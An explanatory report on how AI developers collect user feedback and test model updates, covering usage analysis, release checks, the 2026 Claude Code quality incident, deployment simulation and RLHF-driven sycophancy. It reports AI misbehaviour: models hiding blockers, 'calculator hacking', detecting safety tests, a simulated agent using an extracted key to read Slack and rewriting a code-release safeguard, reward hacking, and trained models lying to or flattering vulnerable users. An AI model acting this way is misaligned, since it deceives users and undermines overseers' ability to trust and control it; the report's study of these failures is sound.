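- Testers at bolt.new, a tool for building apps, kept their first impressions to themselves so as not to sway each other. One of them had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try: the app was running eight searches at once and bypassing a limit on how fast it could send requests.
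- At Shopify, which runs online shops, an engineer had the model translate a large code library into another programming language. It converted almost all of the library in one go, checking its work against the original tests.
- Lovable, another app builder, ran benchmarks while its engineers built apps to get a feel for the model. The engineering lead retried a subway-mapping project that had defeated earlier models, and this one got further.

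These testers knew where earlier models had failed, which makes their judgment more useful than a thumbs-up from an unknown user. Anthropic says their feedback directly shapes the version it releases. But the article is promotional and gives no example of a criticism or a resulting change. Ben Lafferty of Shopify said this was one of the first such trials in which he had no substantial feedback to give. A few days is enough to reword a system prompt or choose between finished versions of a model, but probably not to retrain one. All four companies use Claude for demanding professional work, so Anthropic can learn little from them about people who use it for homework or health questions.

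### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Users' conversations are much better evidence of what people do with the products, and developers already have them. But the conversations contain medical, legal and business secrets, and there are far too many for staff to read. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use models to analyze them, and researchers see only general results.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic's system does this. Suppose a user asks Claude for help with a letter to a landlord about mould in a particular flat.

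1. A model describes the conversation in a few words and leaves out private details. The result might be "write a complaint to a landlord".
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts the descriptions into groups.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
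5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The system arranges what may be thousands of groups under broader headings, and analysts browse the result as a map or a list.

An analyst using Clio might learn how many people want help with letters about housing disputes, but would not see the letters themselves. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it identified the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, and it helped Anthropic find where its safety classifiers flagged harmless conversations or missed harmful ones.

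Clio derives its categories from the data, whereas the system OpenAI used for *How People Use ChatGPT* sorts messages into categories that researchers chose in advance. After a filter removes personal details, models label each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Fixed categories make it easier to compare usage from month to month, but an unexpected use may end up under "other".

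Neither approach mathematically guarantees privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that private details can leak through its layers of protection. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was working to reduce it.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, when it published the results of a trial with outside researchers. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Outside privacy auditors failed to identify any user. In its account of the trial, Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. The outside teams first tested their questions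 on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

### What the usage studies found

The largest of these studies cover more than a million conversations each.

| Study | What it covered | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations on free and Pro plans | Building websites and mobile apps was the largest category, at over 10 per cent |
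| Chatterji and colleagues | One message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year; programming made up 4.2 per cent |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality; about 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability |
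| Anthropic's outside teams | About 250,000 Claude.ai or Claude Code conversations each, April and May 2026 | Stanford's team found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of conversations |

Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, writing and looking up information together made up nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT use. Programming made up only a small share, whereas an earlier Anthropic study put it at 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations. The two figures measure different things, but Chatterji and colleagues think the gap also reflects differences between the products' users. A developer that planned a general assistant from Claude's figures alone would probably build too many features for programmers.

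Usage also depends on what a product already does well. Images and other media grew from 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages to just over 7 per cent in the year to July 2025, spiking when OpenAI released a better image generator. After another image release in April 2026, the share reached 7.8 per cent, according to OpenAI. Many people had presumably wanted pictures before, but this demand wasn't visible in the earlier figures. Nor does a falling share necessarily mean that demand has fallen. Technical help dropped from 12 to about 5 per cent of ChatGPT use in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents and other tools that the study did not count.

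OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* covers messages up to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical and business use, the areas OpenAI has chosen to focus on.

### Permission to use conversations

Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of having their messages used to train models. OpenAI's data on its users therefore leaves out many people who guard their privacy. What a developer can learn from conversations depends partly on the permission it asks for and how long it keeps the conversations.

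In late 2025, OpenAI's published rules allowed it to train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. If a user who had opted out rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. It kept saved chats until the user deleted them, and then normally erased them within 30 days.

Anthropic did not train its models on users' conversations by default when Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024. On 28 August 2025 it revised its consumer terms and asked people with personal accounts to choose whether to allow such training. If they agreed, it would keep their conversations for up to five years. For everyone else, it would normally erase a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. Anthropic also kept rated conversations longer than others, which is why Sharma and colleagues used them to study changes over time.

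Google's Gemini app saved adults' conversations by default and could use them to improve its models. It deleted them after 18 months unless the user chose another period, but if human reviewers had seen a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years. Even when users turned the activity setting off, Google held new conversations for up to 72 hours. All three companies had separate terms for business customers and did not train on their data by default. Companies often revise such rules, so these periods may have changed.

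### Coming back as a measure of success

Developers can track how often users return without asking for ratings or reading conversations. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told The New York Times that this was controversial at a company whose researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

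OpenAI publicly describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that ChatGPT is meant to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that the company looks at return visits because they show that the product is useful. According to four employees, Turley internally declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure in October 2025 and linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to raise the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That goal is consistent with Wong's statement, which mentioned return visits, but her statement gave no number or deadline for "healthy" engagement.

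Wu has said openly that Anthropic releases a new Claude Code feature only if enough staff keep using it. Judging success by use conflicts somewhat with the company's argument against adverts, which is that the most useful conversation may be a short one. The conflict is smaller for a programming tool, since professionals have work to finish and can switch to a rival.

Heavy use can be a sign of trouble. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so a team that aimed for longer conversations could have encouraged unsuccessful ones. The tone of a programmer's messages was also only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they returned the next month. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst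 mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

OpenAI has published a closer measure of usefulness. It reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Trying new tasks suggests that people have found more uses for the product, while extra messages could also come from habit or repeated failed attempts. Neither figure shows whether the answers were right.

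## How is an update tested before everyone gets it?

Ratings and return visits come from a version people already use, but developers also need to judge an update before most people have tried it. In May 2025, OpenAI described a process that runs from automated evaluations to a small A/B test and then a gradual release, with red teaming for some models. Since then, OpenAI has let more of these checks stop a release and has begun testing new models on past conversations.

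### Checks inside the company

Automated evaluations are easy to repeat. A developer keeps fixed sets of prompts, runs each new version through them and compares the scores. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Such sets become less useful as models improve. When OpenAI's models began to get nearly everything right on its older safety evaluations, the company built harder ones from real conversations that existing models had handled badly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It runs these without the outer safeguards, such as classifiers, which could mask weaknesses in the model itself. Developers also make ordinary mistakes in evaluations. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had configured the test wrongly.

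The model designers' "vibe checks" can pick up faults that nobody has written an evaluation for. Red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system misbehave, is for the most capable models and for products that bring new risks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts that attacker models wrote to try to trick it into helping with biological, violent or computer attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, because a model can learn to resist one attacker's usual prompts without becoming harder to trick in general. OpenAI also retried tricks that had worked in earlier rounds.

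Outside testers get less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

### Which checks can stop a release

In May 2025, the OpenAI evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users asking for harmful help. OpenAI also tested answers to people in high-stakes situations, such as someone asking about suicide, and checked its most capable models for dangerous abilities. It measured deception and hallucination (a model stating invented facts), but mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, which is how the flattering update of April 2025 passed testing. OpenAI then promised that hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the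 A/B test looked good.

By September 2026, some tests came earlier. GPT-6 Astra had to pass a set of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within the limits its makers and users set, before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely as a coding agent, and a period of restricted use followed. OpenAI introduced these rules because it thought the model might break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance, and such a model could do damage before any customer had it. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

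A worse score does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 even though, in two tests, they failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had said that deception could block a launch, so it presumably judged this case mild enough, or the instructions effective enough, to go ahead.

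Developers also have to test a model while it is still changing. Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and gave up on tasks too soon. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes the company made in the last three to four days before launch (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That may well answer their complaints, but any test that OpenAI ran before those changes and did not repeat was also of a somewhat different model.

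### What a small trial can find

In an A/B test, real users try the new version on their own tasks, which no set of prompts fully covers. But a small test can miss rare harms. Suppose a new version harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a test with *n* users includes at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, or about 39 per cent for 5,000 users and 99 per cent for 50,000. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got this version, it would harm about 120,000 of them.

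A case can also occur in the test without anyone noticing. The developer would expect about five cases among 50,000 users. If one user in a hundred rates an answer (an invented figure), the chance that any of the five affected users does so is only 5 per cent, and even five thumbs-down would hardly move the group's average. The developer will miss the harm unless it has a measure designed to record such cases.

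Small changes in a rare harm are even harder to detect. Suppose the old version harms one user in 10,000 and the new one harms two. With 50,000 people in each group, the developer would expect about five cases under the old version and ten under the new. But if the two versions were equally harmful, chance alone would still put ten or more of the 15 cases in the new version's group about 15 per cent of the time, so the developer could not safely conclude from this result that the new version was worse.

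OpenAI's A/B tests in 2025 compared users' ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. All three can improve when a model flatters people, so a larger test of the April update would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" stage, in which volunteers try a version early and comment on it directly.

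A gradual release works like a larger trial if the developer watches the results and is prepared to stop. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT's paying users due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Developers also release in stages for other reasons. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

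Rollback, which means restoring an old model, is the last protection, but it only changes future answers. If an agent has already deleted a customer's files, the customer needs a backup to recover them.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained that it had become worse. Nolan (2026) reported on their anger in Fortune on 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the problems to three separate changes in the software and settings around the model. The model's weights had not changed, and companies using Claude through the API were unaffected.

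| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long waits made the program look frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | To make them faster and cheaper to resume | A bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive |
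| 16 to 20 April | Added strict word limits to the system prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy | Coding quality fell |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it acts. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in capability. When people complained, it first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the medium default. Anthropic then made high effort the default again, and later set the default for Opus 4.7 higher still.

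The second change was a software bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. The program should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but it did so at every later turn too, leaving Claude with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast, since the system could no longer reuse stored text and had to process more of it again.

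The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use. It affected only sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had its own models review the faulty code along with the other code needed to understand it, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

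The word limits had also passed several weeks of internal testing. They limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these, which nobody had run on this change before release, showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction.

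The changes affected different users at different times, so their reports were inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. According to Anthropic's own dates, the company had fixed the first two problems and had not yet introduced the third when Fortune's article appeared.

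Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier case. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and the company had the same difficulty with the first complaints.

The 2026 account comes from Anthropic, the company at fault, but it is more credible than a denial would be because Anthropic admits a poor decision and two testing failures in it. The developer Simon Willison wrote on 24 April that the account confirmed the complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic credited users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

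Anthropic also changed its procedures so that more employees would use exactly the version the public gets, since internal use is a weaker test when staff run a different one. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Any change that might make Claude less capable would get a longer trial, more evaluations and a gradual release.

### Turning a complaint into a test

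By July, Cat Wu told Willison, the team had a growing collection of behavioural evaluations, which test how Claude Code acts towards the person using it. The team's older evaluations mostly test capability. They give Claude a fully described task and a complete codebase, then check whether it fixes the bug and passes the tests. A model can do well on these and still annoy people, for instance by stopping partway to ask whether it should go on.

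To test for that complaint, a developer could give the model a job with five parts, let it work without replying to it, and count how many parts it finishes. The team can then run the same test on every later version with little extra work. For a new model, the team runs its whole collection of evaluations to make sure it is better than the model it replaces. Wu's example was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, replacing Opus 4.8.

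Similarly, after a software fault causes an incident, the team adds the code change responsible to a set of tests for its automated code reviewer. Over more than six months, the team let the reviewer work alone on the outer parts of the product, one group of files at a time, after it had caught every problem there. A named employee must still approve changes to the most critical code and to the system prompt.

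These tests mostly guard against the return of known faults, because someone has to run into a problem and report it before the team can write a test for it. People tend to report faults that annoy them, so the tests are also skewed towards those faults. Wu told Willison that the team was not completely confident that a given change to the system prompt was an improvement.

### Replaying past conversations

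OpenAI has a method that can find some faults before anyone complains. It calls this Deployment Simulation, and announced it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
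2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Another model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a lie about using a tool, the forecast for that lie is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, they apply the same checks to real replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

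The prompts are a fair sample of ordinary use, whereas OpenAI's older evaluations use cases chosen for their difficulty. They also look real to the model. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced this suspicion in 41 per cent of samples at one setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and about 99 to 100 per cent of those from traditional evaluations.

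OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests of the method on several releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Evaluations built from difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right, about what guessing would achieve. Half of all forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 7.

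The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 cases, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. A developer most needs to know about these large changes, but can't tell which cases they are until after release.

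The study was unusually open about its weaknesses. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. The model was public by then, but they had not yet looked at the results. They later found errors in two of the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look less impressive.

The researchers' worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before release if the method had existed then. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real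 product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An untested model with real access to a company's systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, and gave that model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past results, and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. The simulated sessions fooled it 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when the second model lacked these resources (50 per cent would mean the judging model was guessing).

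OpenAI used the method on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged simulated task, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when, without asking permission, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that stopped people from releasing unreviewed code.

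OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. As with A/B tests, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The simulation also covers only one reply from each conversation, so it could easily miss a fault that builds up over a long session, such as the Claude Code memory bug. And people may use a more capable model for things that never came up in the old conversations.

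OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share users' private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute, using 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64 per cent of the time.

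## What happens when user approval is used to train a model?

OpenAI's simulations use past conversations to test a model before release. Developers can also train a model on how users react to its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users.

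### Turning choices into scores

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each answer, but a person comparing two answers only picks one. Developers therefore train a second AI system, called a reward model, to score an answer to a given prompt. It learns from a large set of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better one.

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score is ahead of B's:

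P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Arena's ranking uses the same formula in different units, and a lead of 1 here equals about 174 Arena points.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. According to the formula, the person's choice had a 43 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make that choice more likely, by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has compared.

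The choices do not record people's reasons. If people pick the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score flattery about 0.4 higher. The next stage can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised version of this procedure, a lead of *d* multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(*d*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally flattered users in one answer out of ten and β is 0.1, it ends up flattering them in 86 out of 100. If β is 0.5, the figure is only 20. (These numbers are invented.)

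This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes mathematically how people's comparisons lead to a biased reward, and then to a model that agrees more. There is also evidence that reward models pick up this bias in practice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a 2023 Anthropic experiment using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. Models trained on human preferences often scored a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake above a more accurate one.

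### Adding approval to the other signals

Approval is usually only one of several weighted reward signals. A thumbs-up comes without a rejected answer to compare it with, so a developer can train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the approval score.

Take a user who asks whether to leave a job to start a business with an obvious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much of the weight goes to approval:

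| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 per cent | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 per cent | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once approval has more than a third of the weight, because the candid answer leads by 0.2 on quality but trails by 0.4 on approval, and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) is one third. If the flattering answer led by only 0.1 on approval, approval would need more than two thirds of the weight to change the result. The same weight could therefore do no harm on programming questions, where users mostly want code that runs, but produce flattery when people ask about their marriages.

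*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict whether an answer would get a "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Versions trained with more weight on the prediction got more Love reactions, mainly because the chatbot's personality changed. But the version with heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often send a heart when they say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

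### The GPT-4o update

In early 2025 OpenAI was working on another update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report that engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve the model's science, coding and intuition. The engineers then A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

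OpenAI said the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

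Changes that look harmless separately can together make a model favour flattery. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer by 0.2, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer still wins by 0.08 with either change alone, but loses by 0.04 with both. A developer that tests each change separately, as OpenAI did, would see nothing wrong until it combined them.

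Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested HH before its release. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it and the objections were only testers' impressions. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality."

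Users began to complain immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In one of the more serious examples, according to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

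The A/B test had not shown this reaction. One likely reason is that OpenAI measured only how each person reacted to their own conversations. Someone who gets a single compliment may enjoy it, while people who compare screenshots soon notice that ChatGPT gives everyone the same lavish praise.

The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, 28 April. Staff met in San Francisco to find the cause.

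### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published its detailed explanation on 2 May 2025, a week after the release, and the Times article followed in November. According to both, testers had doubts, good measurements outweighed them, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But the Times article is less flattering to the company on several points.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI also admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so perhaps it counted the channel as a discussion and not as a test result. If the employees are right, though, the team had already identified the fault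 by name, and OpenAI made the warning sound much vaguer than it was.

The accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blamed several changes, while the Times reported that the teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Public remarks by two employees support parts of each account. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update was first released with a system message that had unintended effects, which would help explain why editing the prompt helped quickly. OpenAI has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

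The two accounts differ most on the fix. OpenAI said that users were back on an earlier version "with more balanced responses". The Times identifies that version as GG, a late March update that was itself sycophantic. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left much of it. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

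OpenAI promised to let personality problems block a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done for this one. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and some experts were astonished that OpenAI did not already have one. OpenAI said at the time that it was working on one.

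Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. The chatbot visibly changed in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model and validated users less. But some users disliked the new model, and when Nick Turley declared his "Code Orange" in October, he told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people, so OpenAI still had a commercial reason to limit how much it reduced flattery.

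### Learning to please the wrong people

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a more extreme version of the problem five months before HH. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Llama talked to simulated users, and another model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

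| Situation | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| A booking that had failed | Not hearing about the error | To lie that it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having a good time after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
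| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model was almost entirely harmless at first in most of these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with larger models, including one from Google with 27 billion parameters.

For the therapy chats, the researchers also tried a more realistic population in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful support. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them, and encouraged their worst ideas while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible. A developer that looked at average behaviour would see a model that gave good advice 98 per cent of the time.

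Two remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. They first mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped more, but in the booking task the model only manipulated users in a different way. It stopped lying about bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The trained models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding the safety examples even improved some scores without making the model much safer with vulnerable users.

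Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they concede that the reward in the risky-choice task was unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but little about how often it happens in real products. From what has been reported, HH was a milder case. It flattered people generally, so the public noticed within days. A chatbot that flattered only 2 per cent of its users would have been much harder to catch.

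### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether flattering chatbots harm users, even if users like them. They first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the person's "intention to clean up", while the most popular human reply pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

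In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight exchanges (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in two other experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Those effects did not change when the reply was made warmer or more machine-like, or when people were told that a human had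 written it, so a developer cannot expect to solve the problem by making a flattering chatbot sound more neutral.

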